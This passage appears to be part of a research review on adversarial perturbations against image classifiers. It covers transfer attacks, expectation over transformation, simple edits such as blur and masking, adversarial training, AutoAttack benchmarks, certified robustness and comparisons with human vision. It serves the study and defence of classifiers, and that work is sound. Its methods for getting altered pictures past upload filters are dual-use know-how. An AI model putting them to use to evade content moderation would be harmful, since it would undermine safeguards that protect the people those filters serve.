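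*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tested whether random noise could undo a calculated alteration, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. It perturbed pictures from 16 datasets with ten steps of PGD at 4/255, then added random noise of the same size. The noise gave no protection. The linear argument predicts this, because random noise moves the score very little and is about as likely to move it back as to move it further.

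### Perturbations made for another classifier

All of this assumes that the attacker knows the gradients. A perturbation calculated on a stand-in classifier has the right signs for the stand-in, and only some of them will be right for the real target. Under the linear argument with equal weights, if a share a of the signs match the target's, the target's score changes by

(2a − 1) × the full effect

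When half the signs match, the perturbation does no better than random noise. But if 55% match, it keeps a tenth of its full effect, which in the earlier example is 1.5 points per step. Two steps would be enough to overcome the cat's lead of 3 points, whereas random noise would need dozens. If 51% match, it would take ten steps. A perturbation can therefore transfer between classifiers that are only slightly similar, although it has to be larger.

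Real networks resemble one another to some extent. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the networks' broadly linear behaviour. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) says the reasons are unknown, but cites later work arguing that perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same training pictures. The survey also reports that perturbations meant to cause any error transfer readily, while those meant to produce a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on another network.

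How often a perturbation transfers from one network to another depends heavily on both. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' digit tests, perturbations almost never transferred. *RobustBlack* reports success rates of about 1% to 4% for a range of transferred attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations. But *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks trained this way are better than ordinary ones as stand-ins for calculating perturbations that fool other networks.

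### Zooming, blurring and compression

A calculated perturbation may also fail on the very classifier it was made for if the picture is processed first. Suppose a row of four pixels changes by +4, −4, +4 and −4 steps. Halving the picture's width by averaging neighbouring pixels reduces these changes to 0 and 0. A coarser pattern of +4, +4, −4 and −4 would become +4 and −4, keeping its strength. Perturbations calculated pixel by pixel often contain a lot of fine detail, so zooming can remove much of their effect without noticeably changing the picture.

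*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) describes an early test in which researchers printed perturbed pictures and photographed them from different distances and angles. Changing the distance, which changes the size of the object in the photograph, severely disrupted most of the attacks.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) measured how software edits affect perturbations using the destruction rate, the share of successfully perturbed pictures that the classifier gets right again after the edit. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of perturbations made with FGSM or a basic repeated method, and less than 20% of those made with a repeated method that aimed for the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80% or 90% of the perturbations from repeated methods, but no edit destroyed all of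 them. FGSM's perturbations survived best. Perturbations from the repeated methods probably fit the details of one network and one exact picture more closely, which makes them stronger on that picture but easier to destroy.

The high destruction rates don't necessarily contradict the CLIP result, in which noise undid nothing. In that test the noise was no stronger than the perturbation, and PGD had used its whole budget to push the pictures towards a wrong answer. Stronger noise would have a better chance of undoing a perturbation that had only just crossed the boundary.

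*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Athalye and colleagues, addresses the zoom result by including the processing in the calculation. Its method, expectation over transformation, looks for a perturbation that works on average over a chosen range of edits, such as changes in size, angle and brightness. At each step, it applies several randomly chosen edits to the perturbed picture, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Fine detail that helps at one size but hurts at another cancels out, while patterns that help at many sizes remain. The method also limits the average difference between the original and perturbed pictures after the edits, because a viewer or camera will receive the edited versions.

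The edits used to strengthen a perturbation need not include every edit the picture later undergoes. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) strengthened perturbations only against Gaussian noise, with a budget of 15 steps, and they also survived other kinds of edit much better than ordinary perturbations did.

This limits how far an operator can rely on compressing or resizing pictures as a defence. Ford and colleagues list JPEG compression and random resizing among the published defences that later work found did not improve robustness. Compression can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), it did so on 1,000 unperturbed ImageNet pictures, more for a ResNet-50 than for a vision transformer. Ford and colleagues found a far larger loss on pictures with heavy random noise. A network trained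 to cope with noise labelled 57% of them correctly, but only 10% after JPEG compression that people could hardly detect.

### Calculated and simple alterations on an unfamiliar classifier

Blind edits such as blur and colour inversion don't depend on a stand-in, so a mismatch between the stand-in and the target can't weaken them. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, tested whether this makes them as effective as calculated perturbations. They trained networks to tell bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. Each task had 24 networks, one for each combination of image source (two search engines), network design (AlexNet, ResNet18 or VGG11) and class balance (four ratios from 50/50 to 20/80).

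Each of the 24 networks served as both stand-in and target. A stand-in can match its target or differ from it in data source, design and balance, and the eight possible combinations are the DUMB cases. A stand-in picked at random matches the target in all three respects only one time in 24, and has a different design two times in three.

The researchers compared seven attacks that use gradients or scores with six simple edits: blur, Gaussian noise, black and white specks, colour removal, colour inversion and a black square near the centre. They tuned the strength of each attack to fool the attacker's own network as often as possible while keeping the average SSIM at 0.4 or above. Colour inversion has no strength setting, so it could not be adjusted to meet this limit.

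An SSIM of 0.4 permits a lot of damage. In *RAID*, even perturbations with a budget of 32/255 scored above 0.4. The study therefore compares clearly visible alterations and doesn't test whether the tiny perturbations that work with full access also transfer.

The most successful attack was TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM designed to depend less on the exact position of each pixel. For men and women, its flip rate was close to 100% in four of the eight cases. All the calculated attacks did much worse when the stand-in and the target had different designs, and some hardly worked. TI-FGSM's lead is consistent with the zoom results, since a pattern that tolerates small shifts probably relies less on the details of one network.

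Alecci and colleagues then compared each simple edit with each calculated attack in all eight cases, making 336 comparisons per task. The simple edit won 79 times (24%) for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 times (24%) for cats and dogs, and 101 times (30%) for men and women. Most wins came where the network designs differed. Simple edits would probably win somewhat more often against a randomly chosen target, because different designs make up two-thirds of the possible pairings but the count weights all eight cases equally.

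The paper calls simple edits "solid offensive black-box techniques", but it also says that they were generally not effective against these networks. These claims are compatible because a simple edit with a low flip rate can still beat a calculated attack with an even lower one. The black square was the most effective simple edit, but it also altered the pictures most, so its advantage comes partly from hiding what they show.

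Attacks transferred poorly for bicycles and motorbikes, which the networks told apart almost perfectly, and well for men and women, where the networks made more mistakes. Pictures from a class that was rare in training were also much easier to flip. When cats made up only 20% of the training pictures, for instance, getting a cat classified as a dog took less perturbation than the reverse. A filter that looks for something rare may have the same weakness if it is trained on few examples.

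In *DUMB and DUMBer* (2025), Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues repeated the tests on a larger scale. They trained each of the 24 networks per task in ten ways, nine of which included altered pictures, and ran about 130,000 evaluations. TI-FGSM again did best overall. Three other calculated attacks, including Square and the basic repeated method BIM, mostly had flip rates of 20% or less. BIM's rate was below 5% in about a quarter of its evaluations. Averaged over all the cases, the black square and blur sometimes did better than BIM and Square.

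These averages may understate what calculated attacks can do to ordinary networks, since most of the targets had been trained on altered pictures. In 20.5% of comparisons, though, that training made the network easier to fool. Nearly three-quarters of those cases involved attacks that initially flipped at most 20% of pictures. Marchiori and colleagues measure relative change, so a rise in the flip rate from 2% to 3% counts as a 50% loss of protection.

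Both studies tested networks designed between 2012 and 2015 on choices between only two labels. Such a task has only one wrong answer, while ImageNet has 999, many of them close to the right one, so the rates may not apply to larger classifiers. The drop in performance between different designs is expected under the linear argument, because the calculation's advantage comes entirely from having the right signs.

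## How well do classifiers trained to resist alterations hold up?

In adversarial training, a developer calculates perturbations during training and teaches the classifier to label the perturbed pictures correctly. At a budget of 4/255, the best ImageNet classifiers trained this way keep about three-quarters of their correct labels, while an ordinary classifier keeps none. This training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and often doesn't protect against other kinds of alteration.

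### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the largest loss that any permitted change to those pictures could cause. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, credits *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with putting the task in this form:

minimise over the weights: the average over training pictures of [the maximum, over changes of at most ε per pixel value, of loss(picture + change, true label)]

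For a linear classifier, the maximum inside the brackets can be computed exactly, because the worst change reduces the true label's lead by a fixed amount per step of budget. Suppose classifier A gives "cat" a lead of 10 points and loses 3 points per step, while classifier B gives it a lead of 6 and loses 1. Ordinary training favours A. At a budget of 4 steps, A's lead falls to −2 and B's to 2, so adversarial training favours B. But B has a smaller lead on unaltered pictures, so less ordinary variation is enough to make it wrong, which may explain why robustness can reduce accuracy.

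Computing the exact maximum for a large neural network is impractical, so developers approximate it with PGD, the repeated gradient method. They perturb each batch of training pictures, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed versions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* focuses on four ImageNet classifiers trained with three PGD steps per picture, which roughly quadruples the computation needed for training.

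### How AutoAttack tests a defence

Some defences seem strong only because they flatten or scramble the gradients, so attacks that rely on gradients fail to find the small alterations that would still fool the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking.

AutoAttack, the set of four attacks mentioned earlier, is meant to catch such cases without manual tuning. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool. Two of its attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients, so masking doesn't affect it. According to Talluri, when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended classifiers, all but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers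 had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example of the attacks run in sequence on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures at a budget of 8/255. The classifier labelled 46 of the unaltered pictures correctly. The first version of PGD made it mislabel 19 of those. The second, run only on the remaining 27, made it mislabel one more, leaving 26 of the 50 pictures (52%) correctly labelled. A plain PGD attack on the same 50 pictures had left 58% correctly labelled.

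AutoAttack can also miss errors, so RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any accepted test has found. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2020 scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% in a test that ran Square 30 times from different starting points. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2% when testers added perturbations calculated on the network its developers had built it from. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 classified less than 1.5% of pictures correctly under attack. Talluri also cites a newer attack that lowered the accuracy of 16 of 20 defended models more than AutoAttack did.

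Croce and colleagues exclude from the ranking any classifier that behaves randomly, runs an optimisation for each picture or generally has zero gradients, unless the defence has a mathematical guarantee. They do so because these features often obstruct an attack without removing the classifier's errors. Diffusion-based purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean each picture before classification, illustrates the problem. Talluri reports that its apparent robustness collapsed once researchers calculated its gradients correctly and ran enough random trials.

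### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows selected ImageNet results from RobustBench at a budget of 4/255, with flip rates calculated from the two accuracies.

| Classifier | Published | Unaltered | Under attack | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | – | 76.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 53% |
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 64.0% | 35.0% | 45% |
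| XCiT-L12 | 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Swin-L | February 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 25% |
| Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% | 24% |

The last classifier has the highest robust accuracy in the ranking, but an attacker with full access can still make it mislabel about 24% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Counting its ordinary mistakes, it mislabels about 40% of pictures under attack.

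Robust accuracy doubled between 2019 and early 2023, then rose by only a tenth of a point. Larger networks and newer designs probably explain part of the improvement, since XCiT and Swin are vision transformers and Swin-L has about 197 million parameters. The ranking contains no model newer than 2024, so it may not include the most robust classifier of 2026.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports somewhat higher accuracy than RobustBench for the February 2023 Swin-L, with 79.7% on unaltered pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 pictures, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the difference could be chance. The sampled pictures may have been slightly easier, because a ConvNeXt-L from the same developers scored 60.1% on them and 58.5% in RobustBench's ranking.

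Plain PGD with 100 steps did almost as well as AutoAttack against these classifiers. It reduced Swin-L's accuracy to 63.9%, 1.6 points higher than under AutoAttack, and the largest gap between the two attacks on any of the four classifiers was 4.3 points. The classifiers' robustness therefore doesn't seem to depend on gradients that mislead PGD in particular.

Another high figure, 62.1%, appears in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) for an ImageNet Swin-L with an added component called MeanSparse. It needs more caution because it is the standard AutoAttack result, and RobustBench's table gives the same classifier 58.9%. The lower figure probably comes from a PGD attack adapted to the defence, which is how RobustBench explains similar drops for two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same component.

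On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the best classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% on unaltered pictures to 73.7% at a budget of 8/255. Its developers added 300 million synthetic pictures to its training data. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the best classifier falls from 75.2% to 42.7% at the same budget, a flip rate of 43%. Robustness is harder to achieve when more wrong labels are close to the right one.

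### What robustness costs on unaltered pictures

Papers on robust classifiers usually report their accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. Bunzel used published accuracies to compare 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the robust models were, on average, on unaltered pictures.

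| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Compared with the same design | Compared with the median ordinary model | Compared with the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 14.0 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.9 |

The same-design column is the best estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy. It includes only the 90 models that Bunzel classed as exact matches, and leaves out another 94 for which Bunzel had to use the published accuracy of a related design.

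Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy robustness takes away, because the ordinary model may have a different design and far more training data. The best ordinary model on ImageNet is CoCa, which learned from captioned pictures and reaches 91.0%. Bunzel also calculated the gaps without the models that used extra data, but the best ImageNet figure stayed at 91.0%, so the underlying list evidently didn't label those models reliably.

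The same-design comparison may instead understate the accuracy lost to robust training. For many ImageNet networks, Bunzel used ordinary versions trained with the original recipe, although improved recipes were available. Developers often train recent robust models for longer and vary the training pictures more, which can raise accuracy and hide part of that loss.

RobustBench allows a simpler comparison because it tests an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same way as the robust ones. The 2020 robust ResNet-50 is 12.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary one. The gap has narrowed in newer models. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. One ImageNet model was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, although Bunzel calls the gap universally negative.

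Whether robustness is worth the cost depends on how many pictures attackers alter. Let q be the share they alter, C the accuracy lost on unaltered pictures and R the robust accuracy. If an ordinary classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall when

q > C ÷ (C + R)

For the 2020 ResNet-50, C is 12.5 and R is 35.0, so attackers would have to alter more than 26% of all pictures for adversarial training to reduce the total number of mistakes. With Bunzel's ImageNet averages, 8.5 and 46.7, the threshold is 15%. In a private photo library, where nobody is likely to be attacking the classifier, adversarial training would mostly add mistakes. The formula counts every mistake equally, but in a filter for violent uploads, missing one deliberately altered picture may do more harm than mislabelling several ordinary ones. Adversarial training may then be justified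 at a much lower rate.

### Alterations outside the training budget

Adversarial training at 4/255 trains a classifier to resist changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixel values by far more, and Engstrom and colleagues found that robustness to pixel changes was largely independent of robustness to rotation.

Fog can harm an adversarially trained classifier more than an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier labelled 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three adversarially trained ones. Ford and colleagues had noticed the same effect earlier. This is probably because adversarial training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on the broad pattern of light and dark, which fog washes out.

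Fog is an unfavourable example for adversarial training, which Croce and colleagues say helps on average across the ordinary edits in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart of ImageNet-C. One adversarially trained network averaged 82.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet-C, however, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 averaged 36.1% and an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 39.5%. Both figures are slightly more than half of the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the adversarially trained network had no clear advantage against blur, weather and noise.

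In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) slightly transformed the perturbation produced by FGSM, the one-step gradient method, before adding it to the image. Models that had withstood ordinary FGSM became vulnerable to this version, including models considered robust to AutoAttack.

This is surprising because AutoAttack is much stronger than FGSM. Shifting a perturbation sideways doesn't increase its largest pixel change, so it can stay within the original budget. If the shifted perturbation fools a classifier on pictures it still classified correctly under AutoAttack, then AutoAttack missed an error it should have found, and the classifier's measured robust accuracy was too high. That is more likely for defences that mask gradients than for plain adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy list purification with diffusion models among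 the paper's subjects, so their result may partly reflect the weakness of that defence. They conclude that current defences may generalise poorly to attacks they weren't designed for.

Talluri describes a wider test, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the researchers counted only the most damaging attack and strength, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. But this result depends heavily on the maximum strength tested, because a large enough change will defeat any classifier.

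### Guarantees from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a classifier fails on a picture, but it can't prove that no harmful change exists. *Randomised smoothing*, which Talluri credits to Cohen and colleagues (2019), provides a guarantee. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

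Suppose that label would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than one half. Then no change to the picture with a total length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label that the program returns. Length and Φ⁻¹ have the same meanings as in Ford and colleagues' formula. The two formulas are in fact identical if μ, their error rate in noise, is written as 1 − p.

Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat boundary between labels, but here the flat boundary is the worst case. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The attacker gains most if the wrong answers all lie beyond a flat boundary straight ahead. Even then, the share of copies with the original label falls only to

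Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d ÷ σ)

which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

For example, the program might classify 1,000 noisy copies of a colour picture 224 pixels square, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, and label them all "cat". The true share of noisy copies it would label "cat" could still be slightly below 100%, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 99.3%. The guaranteed radius is then 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23.

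That is a small radius for a picture this size. Changing every pixel value by 0.8 steps out of 255 would reach it, while a budget of 4/255 per pixel value allows a total change of length up to 6.1. Classifying more copies increases the radius only slowly. If the program classified 100,000 copies and gave them all the same label, the radius would be 1.91. More noise also increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the copies harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each value by half the brightness scale, so developers have to train the classifier on very noisy pictures.

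The guarantee is only that the label won't change within the radius, so even a wrong label can have a large radius. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of test pictures for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. Accuracy under AutoAttack can't be lower than this, because no attack can succeed where the proof is valid. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

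RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network from 2020 whose proven accuracy of 32.2% at 8/255 almost matches its AutoAttack accuracy of 32.6%. The network was certified by a different method from randomised smoothing. The guarantee comes with a loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, only 44.7% of which the network labels correctly. The best adversarially trained classifier scores 73.7% under attack with the same limit on alterations, but without a proof.

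Work on certified training still uses small networks and budgets. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* follows recent practice by testing a seven-layer network, with a budget of only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Certification software can also be faulty, and Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. A proof for small pixel changes does not cover rotation, blur or masking unless the resulting pixel changes are small enough.

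### When a defender can learn the alteration

Ordinary edits may hurt a classifier's accuracy largely because it hasn't seen them in training. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a classifier learns only from altered pictures. They studied alterations meant to protect privacy by hiding a picture's content from people while keeping the picture usable for training.

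For each type and strength of alteration, the researchers trained a new ResNet-34 from scratch to tell 15 animal species apart, using only pictures with that alteration, and tested it on pictures altered the same way. Without any alteration, accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 6.67% for guessing. With a Gaussian blur whose width, σ, was 70 pixels, accuracy was 57.1%, which kept 63% of the advantage over guessing. The pictures were 416 pixels square and the blur drew on an area 421 pixels wide, so little more than broad patches of colour can have remained.

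Accuracy also stayed high at most block sizes when the researchers turned and flipped small blocks of the picture, swapped colour channels within blocks or inverted pixel brightness. Another alteration discarded the arrangement of pixels but kept roughly the same mix of colours. When it covered the whole picture, accuracy fell to 27.8%, which is still four times the accuracy of guessing. Colour alone evidently helps to distinguish some of these animals, perhaps because they live in different surroundings.

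An operator who knows that people are uploading blurred or inverted pictures can therefore train a classifier on such pictures and recover much of the lost accuracy. Training can't restore information the edit destroyed, but a picture that people can still recognise must retain a lot of information. A fixed blind edit is likely to become less effective once an operator notices it. The experiment doesn't show how well a working filter would do, because each network handled only one alteration at one strength and chose among only 15 labels, while a filter must handle altered and ordinary pictures together.

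A classifier's resistance may also depend on whether the alteration stays the same. Some of the scrambling methods used a secret key, a fixed set of choices about which pixels or blocks to move. Ranke and colleagues also trained networks to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. These networks learned to exploit patterns that the key left behind, and their accuracy fell sharply towards chance when the key changed. A classifier trained on one fixed scramble could have the same weakness, although the researchers report changing the key only for the reordering task.

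Training on a variety of edits can help a classifier handle ordinary damage with little loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. In RobustBench's results, a ResNet-50 trained with mixed pictures and added noise averaged 53.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary version. On unaltered pictures, it scored 76.9% and the ordinary version 76.7%. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the 2020 ResNet-50's accuracy on such pictures by 12.5 points. However, Engstrom and colleagues' results with random shifts and rotations suggest that training on varied edits does little against someone looking for the worst edit.

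## When does a distorted image stop being recognisable to people?

Most of the studies described so far measured only the effect on the classifier. To learn whether an alteration also affects people, researchers have to show people and classifiers the same distorted pictures. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues did this in a darkened laboratory for *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017). Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a patch of noise. The participant then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 kinds of object, such as "dog", "truck" or "bottle". Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

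The glimpse was deliberately short because the networks process a picture in a single pass, and the patch of noise limits the further processing that a human brain would otherwise do. The results therefore understate what people can recognise when they look at a picture for as long as they like.

### How much noise, blur and fading people can take

For the noise test, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale, cut its contrast to 30% and made every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The table shows how large that change could be, in steps out of 255, when accuracy fell to roughly the stated level.

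| | People | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 80.5% | 89.9% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
| Noise that cuts accuracy to about 46% | ±89 | ±26 | ±20 | ±15 |
| Noise that cuts accuracy to about 17% | ±153 | ±48 | ±38 | ±26 |

People withstood between three and six times as much noise as the networks did. Noise of ±89 steps spans more than twice the range from dark to light left in the picture, yet people still named nearly half the objects. At ±26 steps, people's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0%. That implies a flip rate of at least 7% for people and at least 51% for VGG-16.

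As the noise grew, each network increasingly gave the same answer for different pictures, while people kept spreading their guesses across the 16 options. At ±89 steps, AlexNet labelled 92% of the pictures "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labelled 62.5% "dog". Heavy noise would therefore rarely change AlexNet's answer for a picture of a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object, but they did not test this.

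*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), a larger study, compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on twelve distortions. Removing or reversing colour affected people and networks about equally. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. People's advantage at low contrast depended on the network and the file format. In the 2017 tests, VGG-16 still got 17.5% of pictures right at 1% contrast, while people were guessing. Saving the low-contrast pictures as JPEGs instead of in a format that discards nothing lowered VGG-16's accuracy by almost 9 percentage points on average and people's by less than 3.

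People also stop recognising images when the distortion is strong enough. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed later data from the same laboratory, with four participants for each type and strength of distortion. The pictures were 224 pixels square.

| Distortion | Strongest level at which people beat guessing | Next level tested, where they did not |
|---|---|---|
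| Reduced contrast | 3% of the original | 1% |
| Random noise | ±153 steps | ±230 steps |
| Gaussian blur (σ) | 15 pixels | 40 pixels |
| Removal of all but fine detail (σ) | 0.55 pixels | 0.45 pixels |

Doing better than guessing is a low standard, because participants in the 2017 study met it at ±153 steps of noise while getting only one picture in six right. Seven of the 65 distortions, including a quarter turn, a one-pixel blur and a mild scrambling of the picture's wave pattern, made no statistically clear difference to how well people recognised the pictures. With only four people per condition, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

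To compare distortions that look nothing alike, Xu and colleagues put them on one scale, based on how much harder they make the task for people:

score = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undistorted) ÷ standard deviation, undistorted

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. People's logits averaged 2.14 on undistorted pictures (about 89% correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that left people 50% correct would have a logit of 0 and so a score of −7.6. On this scale, a blur of 5 pixels is about as hard for people as a filter set to 1 pixel that keeps only fine detail, although the blur leaves soft blobs and the filter leaves thin outlines on grey. This similarity in difficulty can't be seen from the software settings, which is the same problem that affected the "mild" and "strong" labels of VLM-RobustBench.

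Blurring a photograph until no person can name its contents may not hide them from software trained on blurred pictures. Ranke and colleagues' animal classifier, which was trained this way, was still right more than half the time when the blur was about as wide, relative to the picture, as the 40-pixel blur at which people were guessing. The comparison is loose, because the classifier was tested on colour pictures and people on grey ones, and the categories differed.

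### Where models have caught up

The networks in the 2017 and 2018 studies had learned from ordinary photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on pictures with one type of distortion, it classified such pictures much more accurately than people did, but the improvement did not carry over to other types. A network trained on scattered black and white specks did little better than guessing on the uniform noise described above, though the two look much alike to people. Training on eight types at once gave high accuracy on all eight, but the network got only 11% to 14% right on a ninth type left out of its training. A network trained on that ninth type got more than 70% right.

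More training data helped models more than training on particular distortions did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or redrawn pictures. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures beat the human average over all 17. Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did better than a smaller vision transformer trained on one million. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so these results compare the models with human accuracy at a glance.

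Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Among five versions of ResNet-50, those trained more strongly coped worse with random damage. Rotating the image by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy, but made no clear difference to people. Like people, the same networks relied more on shape and less on texture than nearly all the others, so a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust in the way people are.

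*LAION-C* (2025) tested newer models on specially invented distortions that they had probably never met in training. The best models matched or slightly surpassed people, and were typically ahead when the distortion covered parts of the picture or changed its brightness. People still did better than most models, though not the best ones, on pictures broken into mosaics or corrupted with digital glitches. In Xu and colleagues' test of 31 models, people also often did better once the blur was severe.

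In 2017, adding moderate noise to a photograph would have fooled a good network about half the time, and people would still have recognised the picture easily. To fool the best current models often, a similar edit would probably have to be strong enough to make the picture hard for people to recognise too.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model that is as accurate as people can still fail on pictures that people recognise, because the two may get different pictures wrong. Researchers measure the overlap with *error consistency*:

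κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often two independent guessers with the same accuracies would agree, so κ is 0 when mistakes overlap only by chance and 1 when both observers make mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

Write h for a person's accuracy on the distorted pictures and m for the model's. A little algebra gives the share of pictures that the person gets right and the model gets wrong:

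useful failures = ½ × [(1 − κ) × (h + m − 2hm) + h − m]

For noise of ±26 steps, people's accuracy (h) was about 0.75 and VGG-16's (m) was 0.44. If their mistakes were unrelated, 42% of the pictures would be useful failures, meaning that people recognise them and the model doesn't. If their mistakes overlapped as much as those accuracies allow, the figure would be 31%. A better model might match people, with both at 50% on some harsher distortion. Useful failures would then still make up 25% of the pictures if κ were 0, and 15% if it were 0.4.

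In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that models were closing the gap with people faster in accuracy than in error consistency. Different models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but not the same ones as people. Xu and colleagues confirmed that almost every model agreed less with people than people agreed with each other. The models that came closest to people varied with the severity of the distortion. At moderate difficulty, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers. At high difficulty the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to chance. Models trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, stayed among the closest to people at every level of difficulty.

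An attacker who can look at each picture and query the classifier can keep only the useful failures.

### Thumbnails

Lowering the resolution removes most of a picture's data but keeps its global structure. Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, showed people colour photographs of scenes reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the pixels in a picture 224 pixels square. People could still tell what kind of scene each photograph showed, and they could name four or five of the objects in each with 80% accuracy, even though some of those objects were unrecognisable when shown alone.

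People evidently worked out the objects from the scene around them. A blob on a desk in front of a chair is probably a computer screen. This fits the finding that people become much worse at recognising a tight crop when it shrinks slightly further, since a tight crop has no surroundings to help. It also suggests that people can tolerate a lot of blur if the whole scene stays in view, but much less if the picture shows one object against a plain background.

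In a thumbnail, however, each pixel matters more to a viewer than a pixel in a large photograph does, so a perturbation budget that would be harmless in the photograph can visibly damage the thumbnail. Much of the research into calculated perturbations relies on CIFAR-10, which consists of thumbnails.

### Perturbations that sway people

Perturbations calculated to fool networks can also mislead people who see an image only briefly, although researchers long assumed that they affected only machines. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues calculated perturbations against a group of networks at once and showed the altered images to people for less than a tenth of a second. People had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and made more mistakes when the perturbation pushed the networks towards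 the wrong one.

As a control, the researchers added the same perturbations upside down. The flipped perturbations changed the image by the same amount and looked similar, but they no longer fooled the networks, and people made fewer mistakes than with the upright ones. The extra mistakes therefore came at least partly from the pattern itself. In another version of the test, people had to choose between two labels that were both wrong, and the perturbation still made them more likely to choose the one it was designed to produce.

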